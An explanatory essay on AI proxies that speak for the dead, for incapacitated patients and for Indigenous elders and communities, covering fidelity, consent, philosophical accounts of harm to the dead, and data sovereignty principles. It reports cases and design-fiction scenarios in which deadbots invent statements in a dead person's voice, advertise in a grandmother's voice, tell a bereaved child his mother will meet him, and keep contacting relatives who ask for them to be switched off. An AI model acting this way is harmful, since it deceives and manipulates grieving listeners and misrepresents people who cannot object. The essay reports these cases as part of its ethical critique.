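# AI models that speak for people who cannot correct them

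## What it means for a model to speak for someone who cannot correct it

An AI proxy is a model that answers as a particular person or group, or on their behalf. Companies sell proxies of dead relatives, museums commission them of famous painters, and researchers build them to predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted. The person or group is the proxy's source, and everything the builders use about the source (messages, interviews, survey answers, recordings, other people's descriptions) is the record. A proxy of someone who has died is usually called a deadbot or griefbot, and a proxy of a particular living person is called a digital twin. The source of a digital twin can read its answers and say which are wrong, but many other sources cannot do this for their proxies.

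On 4 August 2025 the American journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an avatar of Joaquin Oliver, one of 17 people a gunman killed at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Oliver was 17 when he died and would have turned 25 on the day of the interview. When Acosta asked how to solve gun violence, the avatar recommended "a mix of stronger gun control laws, mental health support and community engagement", according to TheWrap's *Jim Acosta’s Interview With AI Parkland Shooting Victim* (2025). Semafor reported that Oliver's parents had made the avatar from things their son wrote, said and posted online. His father told Acosta, "This is a very legit Joaquin," according to the Daily Dot.

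Oliver may well have held these views at 17, but nobody can ask him, and nobody knows what he would have thought at 25. A general-purpose chatbot might give roughly the same answer for any victim of a school shooting, so the fact that the answer sounds right is weak evidence that it drew on anything of Oliver's. His parents are the best witnesses available, but they also chose the material, commissioned the avatar and campaign for the cause it was promoting. One critic, quoted in Fox 13 Seattle's *Ex-CNN correspondent Jim Acosta interviews AI avatar of deceased Parkland shooting victim*, objected that Acosta could have interviewed living survivors, "and it would really be their words". Living survivors could also complain to the programme afterwards.

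### The missing check

People often speak for others, and the person they speak for does much to keep them honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes authorisation, which gives a representative standing, from accountability afterwards. In the work of the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, accountability can mean that representatives have to explain what they did, or that the people they represent may punish them for it. In the fullest form of explanation, representatives and the people they represent question each other and find out whether they still agree.

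Mansbridge also says people can rely less on punishment if they pick a representative who already wants what they want. Someone who plans a proxy of herself has to rely on this almost entirely. She can choose the builder and the material and test the proxy, but only beforehand. A source who never planned a proxy had no chance to do any of this.

The law of agency governs people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines an agent as someone who acts for another person, the principal, and "subject to the principal's control". It follows fairly naturally that the agent's power should end when the principal loses that control. Under California's rule, which FindLaw reprints, an agent's power ends when the principal dies or loses capacity, unless the agent has their own stake in the matter.

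Incapacity is common enough that the law provides for it. In England and Wales, a person can sign a lasting power of attorney, which lets someone they trust decide for them after they lose capacity. According to the government's guide *Make, register or end a lasting power of attorney*, anyone worried about an attorney's conduct can complain, and the Court of Protection can remove the attorney. The power usually ends because the person who granted it has died, as the companion guide *When a lasting power of attorney ends* explains. An executor then carries out the will, which the dead person signed, and cannot add clauses to it.

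Outside the law, a person can become a spokesman without any authorisation. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others* (2024), argues that an audience confers the role, for example by inviting someone to stand in for a group or by treating that person's statements as the group's. Salkin writes about human spokespeople, but her account closely fits the Parkland interview. Acosta invited the avatar to speak on gun policy and told Oliver's father that he really felt he was speaking with Joaquin. On Salkin's account, that was enough to make the avatar Oliver's spokesman to that audience, whatever Oliver would have wanted.

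Salkin thinks unelected spokespeople for oppressed or marginalised groups can still act permissibly if they accept duties to consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. Spokespeople can fulfil these duties only if they and the people they represent can communicate with each other.

### Who could still object

How much of the check remains depends on the source. When the source has died, only the relatives and friends who knew them can object, and each of these survivors knew one side of the person. A daughter can say that her mother never used a certain word, but she may not know what her mother told a colleague about the marriage, and neither she nor the colleague knows what the mother would have thought of events after her death. Survivors' memories can also give way to the proxy's version. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not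 Say That* (2026) describes interviews with deadbot users at Fudan University in Shanghai, in which one woman could not tell whether her simulated grandmother's story about a scarf was something she had forgotten or something the software had made up.

Some patients who have lost capacity can still object in a limited way. A person with advanced dementia, for example, may push a spoon away. But such a patient usually cannot follow the proxy's reasoning and say where it goes wrong. Relatives, doctors and courts can step in, but they may not have heard the patient's views on this particular treatment. Even if they did, the patient stated those views while well, before ever living in their current condition.

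When people know an elder only from recordings, descendants and the wider community are the ones who can object to what the model says. They may recognize that the elder would not have told a story to outsiders, or at that time of year, but they cannot recover what the elder left out because the interviewer didn't ask. In *Generative Ghosts*, a paper on the design of AI models of the dead, Morris and Brubaker (2024) see promise in preserving elders' collective wisdom and the knowledge of dying languages. But as a language loses speakers, fewer people can catch the model's mistakes in it.

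Communities that were not consulted are an unusual case because their members are often alive and able to object, but don't know that a company or a ministry has put a question to a model of them. Once they find out, they can correct it, though a single member cannot know what the rest would say, and members may disagree. The builder could restore this check by consulting them. That isn't possible for every group. Morris and Brubaker mention proxies for types such as a "citizen of Pompeii", and no citizen of ancient Pompeii is alive to correct one.

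### Why the model answers anyway

Suppose a retired nurse called Ana wants to leave her family a model of herself. She records six hours of interviews, hands over 3,000 messages, answers a set of test questions, and then dies. This amount of effort is realistic. Re;memory, a commercial service that Morris and Brubaker describe, starts with a seven-hour session of filming and interviews.

Ana's proxy runs on a language model, a program that calculates how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. Its developers first have it guess the next piece throughout an enormous body of writing, and after each round they adjust its internal numbers to make the right pieces more probable. To produce an answer, the program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and calculates again. Further training enables it to hold a conversation. The result, before anyone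 adds anything about Ana, is the base model. The builder then adds her record, for instance by placing parts of it before each question, which shifts the probabilities towards her vocabulary, stories and opinions.

The model's output is a guess about a person. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, a Cambridge researcher who studies deadbots, described it as a "prediction" of how the person would probably react at this moment and in this context.

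A search through Ana's messages can return nothing, but her proxy can always produce text, because some next word is always the most probable. If Ana wrote forty messages about her sister, those messages shape what the proxy says about the sister. If she never mentioned euthanasia, the proxy can still produce a paragraph on it, based largely on the base model's general patterns, such as what retired nurses who write a bit like Ana tend to think. Developers can train a model to say "She never talked about that" instead, and builders can instruct it to. But the instruction to stay in character makes that reply less likely, since a mother generally has some answer when her daughter asks her a question. The answers about the sister and about euthanasia come in the same warm voice, so the reader cannot tell which one is based on Ana's messages.

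According to Spitale and Germani's *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), a system that generates new answers will inevitably attribute to the dead things they never said. One remedy they raise is to limit the avatar to the person's recorded words. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his father, Fred, works this way, returning only exact quotations from the papers Fred left. It can still mislead, because the software matches Fred's sentences to questions he wasn't answering when he wrote them. Spitale and Germani also mention giving families a veto over a bot's output, but relatives would then be judging on the dead person's behalf with only their own knowledge of that person.

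### Three things fidelity can mean

Fidelity is how closely a proxy's answers match those the source gave or would have given. That covers three different standards.

The narrowest standard is that the model's answers match the source's recorded words. When asked about Ana's first night shift, her proxy should give the story she told in the second interview, with the same details. Anyone with the transcript can check whether it does.

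A stricter standard requires a proxy to match the source's views as they were when last recorded. Suppose Ana wrote in a 2016 message that nurses should never strike, then explained in her final interview that the pandemic had changed her mind. A proxy that quotes the message accurately would still misrepresent her later opinion. This standard also covers opinions she held at the time of that interview but never wrote down. Only Ana could say what those were, so she answered test questions while she still could.

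The third standard is what the source would say today. Three years after Ana's death, the nurses at her old hospital vote on a pay offer, and her granddaughter, who works there, asks the proxy how Ana would vote. The record contains nothing about the offer.

A single answer can meet the first standard and fail the third. In her last interview, Ana told her daughter to keep the family house because the daughter's brother had nowhere else to live. He has since bought a flat in another city. When the daughter asks about selling, the proxy repeats Ana's sentence word for word. The answer matches Ana's words and the view she held when last recorded, but it is very probably wrong about what she would say now, because her reason no longer holds.

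That example is easy only because Ana stated her reason. The third standard usually has no known correct answer, and even the question can be unclear. "What would Joaquin Oliver say today?" might refer to a boy of 17 who has read eight more years of news, or to the man of 25 he would have become after eight years of college, jobs and arguments. Morris and Brubaker describe a similar choice for designers between a static proxy, which stays as the person was, and an evolving one, which may take in new events or even simulate ageing. They warn that an evolving proxy can end up far from the person. A static one goes on giving old answers to people whose circumstances have changed. The classicist Kathleen Coleman doubts that anyone can script another person safely, however well they knew them. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) quotes her telling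 a panel, "Nobody is ever completely predictable."

An answer might meet all three standards and still be one the source would have kept from this particular listener. Morris and Brubaker give the example of a son who is told by a proxy, perhaps correctly, that his father strongly preferred his sibling.

### Speaking about, speaking as, deciding for

How faithful a proxy must be, and in what way, depends on what people use it for. Ana's daughter could ask for a summary of everything her mother said about the house. The proxy would then be speaking about Ana, and might say, "In her last interview she wanted you to keep it, because your brother needed somewhere to live." This answer is in the third person and the past tense, and it refers to a specific interview, so the daughter can check it against the record. If it is accurate, she can see for herself that her mother's reason no longer applies.

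The proxy could instead speak as Ana and say, "I want you to keep the house." Morris and Brubaker call this the reincarnation style, as opposed to representation, and they list the small choices that produce it, such as the pronoun, the tense, the name and whether the software may claim to be alive. What Ana recorded and what the software invented are now both in her voice, with a mother's authority. Spitale and Germani worry about people who make life decisions "because my AI mom said so". People have always imagined what the dead would reply, at gravesides and in letters, but they know they are imagining it. In the most extreme case, the listener doesn't know there is a proxy. Morris and Brubaker cite a report that some customers of a Chinese company, Super Brain, use its video calls to avoid telling an elderly relative that someone has died.

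Speaking as someone requires better evidence than speaking about them, because the listener no longer has a way to notice when the model gets the person's views wrong. The model's builder should be able to show that it matches those views, including ones the record barely covers.

Deciding for the source requires still more than speaking for them. Morris and Brubaker raise the open question of whether a proxy might represent a dead person in a dispute over the estate, help to manage a trust, or advise on end-of-life care for a patient who can no longer choose. A daughter can disregard a sentence she doubts, but a house sale is hard to reverse and the withdrawal of a ventilator usually cannot be reversed. A decision is also made under present circumstances, so it normally requires the third kind of fidelity, which has the least evidence behind it. It also needs a kind of permission that speech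 does not. Salkin holds that an audience can make someone a spokesman, but that only the group's own authorisation gives a spokesman the power to make concessions in its name.

People can easily move from one of the three uses to another. Oliver's father made the avatar partly to hear his son's voice again, and he also plans for it to take part in onstage debates about gun violence. In Arizona, the family of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident, wrote a statement for a video avatar of him. O'Grady reports that an appeals court later overturned the killer's sentence because the trial judge had relied on the video. Ana's daughter could go through all three uses in an afternoon by asking what her mother said about the house, asking her "mother" what to do, and forwarding the reply to her brother as the reason not to sell.

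## Permission to model an individual

Ana's builder can ask for her permission, because she is alive when the work begins. Some builders have nobody to ask because the person they are modeling has already died. In 2024, a video in India showed a deepfake of the Tamil Tigers founder's daughter, who had died more than a decade earlier, urging Tamils to fight for freedom. She and Joaquin Oliver died before this technology existed, as Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) points out, so neither could have agreed to it or refused. The builders could have wronged them only if it is possible to wrong a dead person. If it isn't, a builder has only the living to worry about, and asking the source for permission is little more than a courtesy.

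### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Suppose that a year after Ana's death, a former colleague asks her proxy about the worst night of her career. The proxy replies, in her voice, that she once gave a patient the wrong dose and let a junior nurse take the blame. This never happened. The base model generated a regret that a nurse might have, and the colleague believes it and passes it on. Ana's daughter is upset when she hears the story, and she has an obvious complaint, though it is less obvious that Ana has one.

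The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave the classic reason for thinking she does not. He argued that nobody need fear death, since it is absent while we live and "when death comes, then we do not exist", in the translation that Futility Closet prints. Later philosophers applied the argument to everything that happens after death. On this view, a harm has to happen to somebody, and Ana no longer exists when the proxy invents the wrong dose.

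The idea that the dead can be wronged is easier to accept when a living person has a grievance too. In 2020 the rapper Kanye West gave Kim Kardashian, then his wife, a hologram of her dead father, which told her she had married the "most genius man in the whole world". Index on Censorship suspects that West steered the script. Kardashian called it the most thoughtful gift of a lifetime, so an Epicurean, who believes the dead cannot be harmed, would find no victim here. Many people will still feel that West took a liberty with her father.

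The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977), in *Harm and Self-Interest*, tried to make sense of that feeling without assuming an afterlife. On his account, people have an interest in whatever they have a stake in, and to harm them is to set back those interests. He distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, which happens when the thing wanted comes about, from its satisfaction, the contentment people usually feel when they believe it has. A comforting lie could make a mother content that her children are flourishing, but her want is fulfilled only if they are. Death ends contentment and some interests, such as the interest in enjoying a house or writing a book oneself. But a person's good name, political cause and children can still fare well or badly after the person dies.

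Feinberg argues that a person can be harmed without ever finding out, because this already happens to the living. If someone makes Feinberg an object of scorn in a distant part of the country, that damages his interest in his reputation even if he never hears of it. He then imagines an enemy who waits until Feinberg is dead and forges documents to show that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist, and asks what relevant difference his death has made.

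Feinberg's main argument compares versions of one story, in which a man gives thirty years to building an institution. In one version it collapses a month before he dies, and his friends hide the news from him. In another it collapses within a year or so after his death. He dies contented in both, so if the earlier collapse harmed him, it is hard to see why the later one did not. Finally, Feinberg adds conspirators who cause the collapse by spreading lies and breaking their promises to him. Feinberg argues that the lies defame someone, who can only be "the person lied about".

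Ana's false confession closely resembles the forged documents, except that no enemy is involved. She cared all her working life about being a careful nurse, so the confession harms an interest of hers. A wrong ingredient in her soup recipe would harm her barely, if at all, so counting the proxy's errors is a poor way to measure how much they harm her. Flattering errors are harder for Feinberg to classify as harms. If the proxy falsely credits Ana with saving a child's life, her reputation improves, and on his account she is harmed only if she also wanted people to know the truth about her. Similarly, West's script harmed Kardashian's father only if he would have minded it.

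Feinberg admitted that his account might still contain "elements of paradox", since it leaves interests without an owner. George Pitcher, in his 1984 article "The Misfortunes of the Dead", argued that the owner and victim is the person who used to be alive, whom he calls the ante-mortem person. He agreed that nobody is left after death, writing that "The dead, if they exist at all, are so much dust" (quoted by Franchitti in *I Owe It to Her*). Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, explains the timing through Pitcher's example of Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Pitcher supposes that a genetic condition made the early death inevitable. Berkeley then had the misfortune of a son who was going to die young, whether or not he knew it, and would have had it even if he had died before William. William's death makes this true of the earlier time without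 changing anything that happened then, just as the end of the world during the next presidency would make it true that the current president is the last but one.

On this view, while Ana was recording her interviews, she was already a woman whose proxy would slander her. Feinberg took much the same position in 1984. The idea also appears in legal scholarship on deadbots, where Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey ask whether a bot could harm the deceased's "antemortem persona".

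Hauskeller thinks Pitcher's account involves backward causation after all. He argues that the slander was only a possibility while Ana was alive, and that if it was already true that it would happen, nobody could have prevented it. Pitcher's defenders can answer that a statement about the future may be true without making the event unavoidable. Hauskeller's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines a philosophical masterpiece that burns after its author's death. Two centuries later a secret copy turns up and makes the author famous, but eventually the work is forgotten again. If later events can make a life better or worse, how good the author's life was is never settled. The same would be true of Ana's life if one version of her proxy slandered her and an update corrected the slander.

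He argues that builders can still wrong the dead, even though they cannot harm them. Harming people requires affecting them, as you do when you kick them. Wronging them is more like remembering or vilifying them, which you can do whether or not they still exist. On his account, the false confession therefore wrongs Ana without harming her. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* denies that we have any duties to the dead. In its example, a man called Jimmy sells Mrs White's laundromat after her death and squanders the proceeds. If that harmed Mrs White while she was alive, the article objects, it is as though one could reach back through the decades and "pop great-granddad on the nose".

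Ernest Partridge answered Feinberg in 1981. "Nothing happens to the dead," he wrote, in a passage that opens *The interests of the dead*, a chapter by the philosopher Geoffrey Scarre. Partridge argued that interests need someone to have them, and a dead person no longer exists. He granted that slandering a living person who never feels the effects is no different from slandering a dead one, but concluded, unlike Feinberg, that neither is a harm. He accepted this reluctantly, and insisted that both are wrong for another reason. Alfred Nobel left money for his prizes because he trusted later generations to carry out his will. If his heirs had overturned it on the ground that he could no longer care, they would have had less reason to trust that anyone would respect their own wills. In 1987 Joan Callahan, another sceptic, similarly explained wills as a practice that lets living people protect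 what they care about now.

On this view, breaking an agreement about a proxy is wrong because it damages trust. Ana hands over 3,000 messages because she believes the builder will keep to the terms when she can no longer check. If builders generally thought their obligations ended when a client died, few people would hand over anything. This explanation fits Ana's case better than Oliver's, because Oliver made no agreement.

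The dispute over harm therefore matters less when there is an agreement. Feinberg, Pitcher, Hauskeller and Partridge would all condemn a builder who broke a promise to Ana. They would disagree about cases where the source never agreed to anything, especially if the proxy pleases every living person who hears it.

### Remains and rituals

Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi regard the messages, photographs and posts that people leave behind as an informational corpse. They argue that companies should treat this data much as museums treat human remains, which the International Council of Museums requires its members to handle with respect for human dignity. By analogy, they argue, a company may not use someone's digital remains solely as a means to an end such as profit. This rule would allow a company to charge a fee, but not to keep a simulation of a dead grandmother online only because her voice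 helps sell groceries.

The analogy does not solve the earlier puzzle, which arises for bones as well. Scarre, in *‘Sapient trouble-tombs’?*, asks how anything archaeologists do to a person's remains could wrong someone who no longer exists. But the analogy does offer a set of habits that people already follow without having settled the philosophy. It fits the record better than the proxy, because Ana left the messages herself, whereas the sentence about the wrong dose is new, and a museum that displays a skeleton does not attribute new words to the dead person.

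Speaking for the dead has a respectable history. In the third century BCE, the Confucian philosopher Xunzi defended a ritual in which a living person impersonated the dead so that mourners could address them again. He valued the ritual because it gave form to grief and longing, whether or not the spirits were really present, and mourners could act as if the dead had returned without being deceived. According to Index on Censorship, the American philosopher Alexis Elder uses this precedent to argue that deadbots can have a proper place in mourning.

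This is a good answer to the charge that impersonating the dead is always a fraud or an insult, but it is less help in judging a particular product. A ritual takes place on a set occasion, everyone present knows who is playing the part, and people in that culture could expect their own descendants to do the same for them. A deadbot on a phone is available at any hour, to a granddaughter who may be alone with it, and the person it imitates may never have imagined such a thing. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska told Science News, in *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, that no universal ethical framework is possible here, since one culture may embrace what another rejects. A builder therefore cannot infer permission from some tradition that would have given it.

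### What a general "yes" leaves open

At the end of Ana's last interview, the builder asks whether she is happy for her family to have a model of her. "Yes, of course," she says. The builder's question combines at least five separate questions, so her consent is less clear than it sounds.

| Part of the permission | What Ana's "yes" plainly covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | The interviews and the 3,000 messages | Letters and work emails that turn up later |
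| Being simulated | A model that answers in writing | A copy of her voice, or a moving image |
| Listeners | Her children | Her son's former wife, grandchildren not yet born, the public |
| Uses | Telling family stories | Advice about the house, training student nurses, a union campaign |
| End date | Nothing | A year, twenty years, or as long as somebody pays |

Even the messages are not entirely Ana's to give, because somebody else wrote half of each conversation. In one, a friend from the ward describes a miscarriage she had told nobody else about. Ana can agree to the use of what she wrote herself, but she cannot agree on behalf of her friend or the patients she mentions.

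Permission to use the data is also not permission to simulate Ana. Many people would leave their letters to an archive but hate the idea of a program writing new ones. Morris and Brubaker describe a range of designs for models of the dead, and someone who welcomes one may dislike another. Moving between designs is technically easy. DeepBrain AI, a South Korean company, claims to need only a photograph and ten seconds of speech to make an avatar, so Ana's six hours of recordings are more than enough for a talking likeness that she never discussed.

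People tell different things to different relatives. Ana told her daughter that she had worried for years about her son's drinking, and she didn't want him to know. A permission for "the family" lets the proxy pass the remark on to him. A permission for each listener, tied to particular parts of the record, could prevent this, but it takes the builder more work and requires Ana to think about who should hear what.

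Ana's permission is most limited in the uses it covers. Suppose the nurses' union asks to have her proxy speak publicly during a pay dispute. In her final interview, Ana said she had come to believe that it is acceptable for nurses to strike, so the union could fairly claim that she was on its side. But she kept her politics out of work for decades, and holding an opinion is different from agreeing to campaign for it, so the builder cannot infer her permission from her views.

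An end date matters more here than in most agreements. A living person who gives vague permission can withdraw it later, which makes up for much of the vagueness. Once Ana dies, she can no longer withdraw hers, so without an end date it stays in force through changes of owner and base model that she could not have foreseen. A fixed term partly replaces the option to withdraw. She might allow the proxy to run for five years and name her daughter as the person who may renew it, within limits Ana has written down. The safest rule is to assume that she has not agreed to anything she did not list.

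### Consent from the people who will listen

Even if Ana fills in every row of that table, her answers leave out the people who will have to talk to the proxy. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, both at the University of Cambridge, focus on this problem in a 2024 paper on what they call re-creation services. They distinguish data donors, whose data goes into the deadbot, from data recipients, who hold that data after the death, and service interactants, who are meant to talk to the deadbot. Ana is a donor. Her daughter, who has the messages on her phone, is a recipient, and also becomes an interactant if she talks to the deadbot. Ana's grandson might be only an interactant.

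The researchers used design fiction, inventing three companies and imagining their customers. The scenarios are therefore evidence of what could go wrong with existing technology, not of how often it does.

One imaginary company, MaNana, simulates grandmothers. Bianca, aged 35, uploads the texts and voice messages of her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier, before most people had heard of such services. At first the bot impresses her by reproducing even Laura's dialect and typing errors. After the free trial of the premium version ends, the bot uses Laura's voice to recommend a delivery service while Bianca is making carbonara from Laura's recipe. She feels that she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to say a proper goodbye, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the bot. Bianca may well have been right that Laura would not have minded a simulation, but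 that does not mean Laura would have agreed to advertise a delivery service.

In the scenario about a company called Paren't, a dying mother gives full permission for a bot to imitate her. She collects her own recordings, corrects the bot's answers and agrees with her husband that it should comfort their eight-year-old son. The boy is the person most exposed to the bot, but he is too young to consent. After his mother's death he speaks of her in the past tense, and the bot corrects him, saying that she will always be there. Later it starts to describe meeting him in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska conclude that these services should exclude children, at least until somebody can show that the services do no harm.

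The last scenario concerns Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care. He secretly makes a deadbot of himself with a service called Stay and prepays for twenty years. A few days after the funeral, his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, each receive an email with a link. Simon ignores his and gets reminders, some written by the bot in his father's voice. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting, then exhausting, and feels guilty about stopping. When she and Simon ask the company to switch the bot off, it refuses because its contract was with Henry.

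The researchers accept that Henry meant this as a gift. But in the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, Nowaczyk-Basińska points out that the relatives who receive such a farewell may not be ready to grieve that way. The researchers recommend mutual consent, meaning that the company needs the donor's agreement to make the bot and each listener's agreement before introducing them to it. They also want listeners to be able to leave later, but that isn't enough by itself, because Simon can opt out of emails from his dead father only after he has received one. They would also keep deadbots off social media and confine them to a dedicated site that sends no reminders elsewhere, so that nobody meets one by accident.

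It seems, then, that the invitation should come from the company or a relative, in their own words. If a message in Henry's voice asked whether Simon would like to hear from Henry, Simon would be hearing from the bot before he had a chance to refuse. Mutual consent is less decisive when the survivors disagree. If Simon had wanted the bot deleted and Rebecca had wanted to keep it, each could have decided whether to talk to it, but those decisions would not have settled whether the company should delete it.

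### When the dead left no instructions

Ana's husband died fifteen years before she recorded anything. He left a drawer of letters and about forty voicemails, but no record of his views on chatbots. Their son would like a proxy of him too. Since he left no permission to interpret, somebody has to choose a default for whether to allow one.

One option, which Öhman and Floridi favour, is to forbid services from recreating relatives and friends who never agreed. The case for a ban is that wrongly forbidding a proxy does less harm than wrongly allowing one. If the husband would have liked the idea, a ban denies his son a proxy, but the son still has the letters and voicemails. If the husband would have hated it, a proxy attributes new words to him and, as Index on Censorship notes of the dead generally, he has no redress. His silence isn't evidence either way, because nobody would have thought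 to ask him while he was alive. But a ban would exclude nearly everyone who has died so far. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also think it is unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify that a donor had consented.

They propose that companies question the relatives instead, with prompts about, for example, whether the dead person ever talked about how people should remember them. This comes close to the other obvious default, which is to let relatives decide. Families already choose what happens to a body between death and burial. They usually know more about the dead person than a company or a court does, and they will suffer if the proxy is a bad one. They can also be asked to judge as the husband would have judged, as relatives sometimes are for patients who cannot speak for themselves. But the prompts go to the person who has already decided to buy, and a son who misses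 his father will probably conclude that his father would have welcomed the proxy. Relatives may also disagree. Ana's daughter may think that her father, who hated being photographed, would have loathed the idea. One family's permission is also not enough when the stories in the record belong to a community.

A more permissive default would presume consent for private use and require explicit permission for anything public or commercial. The son could talk to his father's proxy at home, but could not put it on a stage or sell it. No one needs permission to reread a father's letters and imagine his reply. On Feinberg's account, much of what the dead still have at stake, such as their reputation, depends on what other people believe, so a conversation nobody else hears risks less. A rule against private use would also be very hard to enforce now that an ordinary chatbot can produce a passable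 imitation from a few pasted letters. But use at home is not fully private, because the letters pass through a company's servers and the son can forward an answer to his sister in seconds. Even a conversation that stays at home may expose things the father kept from his son in particular.

Presuming consent makes most sense if most people would consent, but the little survey evidence available suggests they would not. The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki surveyed 222 adults in the United States. About 58% found it acceptable to recreate a dead woman digitally if she had agreed to it, against 3% if she had objected. Asked about themselves, 59% did not want to be recreated. The survey is small, and it compared explicit consent with explicit refusal, so it provides little direct evidence about people who left no instructions. People might also answer differently about a text-only model that only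 their children could use. Still, on these figures, a builder who presumed consent would be wrong more often than right.

A program that needs less permission might meet the son's wish. When he asks what his father thought of the sea, it could find the right letter and show it to him with its date, without inventing anything. His and his sister's agreement seems enough for that, provided the letters contain nothing their father had asked anyone to keep private. A program that answers as his father would need more permission, and forty voicemails are not a reason to think his father would have given it.

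## Permission to model a community or its elders

Ana's children may disagree about making a proxy of their father, but few people outside the family have any claim on his letters. Recordings of an elder, by contrast, often contain songs, stories and place names that were not the elder's alone to give away.

Suppose a linguist recorded an Indigenous elder for 22 hours in 1974. The elder talked about her childhood, named the bends of a river, told a story that her people tell only in winter, and sang a song that belonged to her sister-in-law's family. She agreed to let a university archive the tapes for students and her own people to hear. She died in 1991. The university now wants to build a proxy that answers questions in her voice.

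The elder agreed to an archive, not a proxy, so the university has much the same problem as it would if she had given Ana's general "yes". But a fuller agreement would not have been enough. She could have allowed the use of her childhood memories. Her sister-in-law's family let her sing their song, but that did not entitle her to let a computer sing it to strangers. The names of the river bends might lead a visitor to a burial ground, and that concerns everyone with relatives there. Ana's builder could at least telephone the friend whose miscarriage appears in the messages, but no single person can give permission for the winter story.

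People also share a language, and a proxy can change it. An elder's proxy would generate sentences she never said, and if few fluent speakers remain, learners may pick up its mistakes. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that some Indigenous communities regard their language as coming from or belonging to the land, and that there may be local understandings of who owns it. On that view, a fluent speaker has no right to license the language.

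Because her community regarded her as an elder, a stranger who hears "we never fished there" in her voice will probably take it as the word of her people. The university therefore also needs the community's permission, though this doesn't replace her own. A tribal council couldn't offer her voice against her wishes, just as she couldn't offer the song.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Data normally falls under the laws of the country where it is stored. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge, wherever it is stored. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Roberts and Montoya, 2023) dates the published concept to 2016, but Indigenous peoples had been guarding their knowledge for much longer. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) defines data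 to include health records and censuses, as well as oral histories, clan knowledge and information about animals and places.

First Nations in Canada set out one of the earliest versions in the 1990s and called it OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nation owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns her personal information. It controls how others collect and use that information, and can access it wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, and the other three are hard to enforce without it. The elder's people might own her stories in principle but still need a librarian's permission to hear them. OCAP belongs to First Nations, and Inuit and Métis organisations have written their own research principles.

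In Aotearoa New Zealand, the charter of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, described data as "a living taonga", or treasured possession. The network's 2018 principles cover authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Under them, Māori decide which of their data is open and which is restricted. All use should rest on free, prior and informed consent, and where that consent is vague, governance must be stronger to compensate. This last requirement fits the elder's tapes well, because nobody can now make her consent more precise.

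In 2018, Maiam nayri Wingara, an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander collective in Australia, issued a statement on Indigenous data. The collective claimed control over this data throughout its existence, including its creation and the infrastructure that holds it, and a right to stay out of data projects that do not respect the statement's principles.

In November of that year, Indigenous researchers and their allies met in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft principles that could apply worldwide. They compared existing Indigenous documents with those of the open data movement, whose best-known standard is FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable). According to Carroll and colleagues, they concluded that the open data documents dealt adequately with the data, and that the Indigenous ones focused more on people and purposes. A library could make the elder's tapes fully FAIR, with clear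 labels and access conditions, without asking her people what those conditions should be. The workshop produced CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

Little of this has the force of law. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) affirms that Indigenous peoples have the right to control their cultural heritage, but Te Kotahi Research Institute (2024), a Māori research institute at the University of Waikato, notes that the declaration created no direct means of enforcement. Copyright in a recording usually belongs to whoever made it. The university may therefore have the legal right to build the proxy and still lack permission.

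### What CARE would require of a builder

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) covers data in general and never mentions language models or synthetic voices, so a builder has to work out what each principle means for a proxy.

Collective benefit means that the elder's people should gain from the work. A university gets publications from almost any project, so it can easily mistake its own benefit for theirs. The builder should find out what the community wants from the tapes before proposing anything. If the school wants searchable transcripts, a model that speaks as the elder is the wrong product. If the community does want a proxy, its members should be able to use it without paying, and any income should return to them. For *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024) interviewed 17 researchers who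 work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. All 17 stressed that projects must start from a community's need. Most of them were not Indigenous, so the study is better evidence of what experienced researchers have learned than of what communities think.

Under the second principle, authority to control, Indigenous peoples determine how they "are represented and identified within data". A proxy is a representation, so this authority should cover its name, its voice, its listeners and the subjects it must avoid, as well as the tapes. It should also include the power to withdraw material later, but how that can be done depends on how the builder uses the recordings. Tuning a model means training it further on the recordings. Each story slightly changes the same internal numbers, so nobody can later remove the winter story on its own. The dependable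 remedy is to tune a fresh copy without it. If the program instead looks up transcripts each time someone asks a question, the community can have one taken out the same day. A careful builder would keep restricted material out of the tuning altogether and run the proxy on a machine that the community can switch off.

Responsibility largely concerns what happens after launch. CARE asks people who use the data for "meaningful and openly available evidence" of how they support the community's self-determination and benefit. For a proxy, this could be a regular account of who used it, what it got wrong and what the builder did about it. The builder should also invest in local skills, for example by training community members to run the proxy. The fluent speakers who check the proxy's language may be few, elderly and already in demand, so the builder should pay them.

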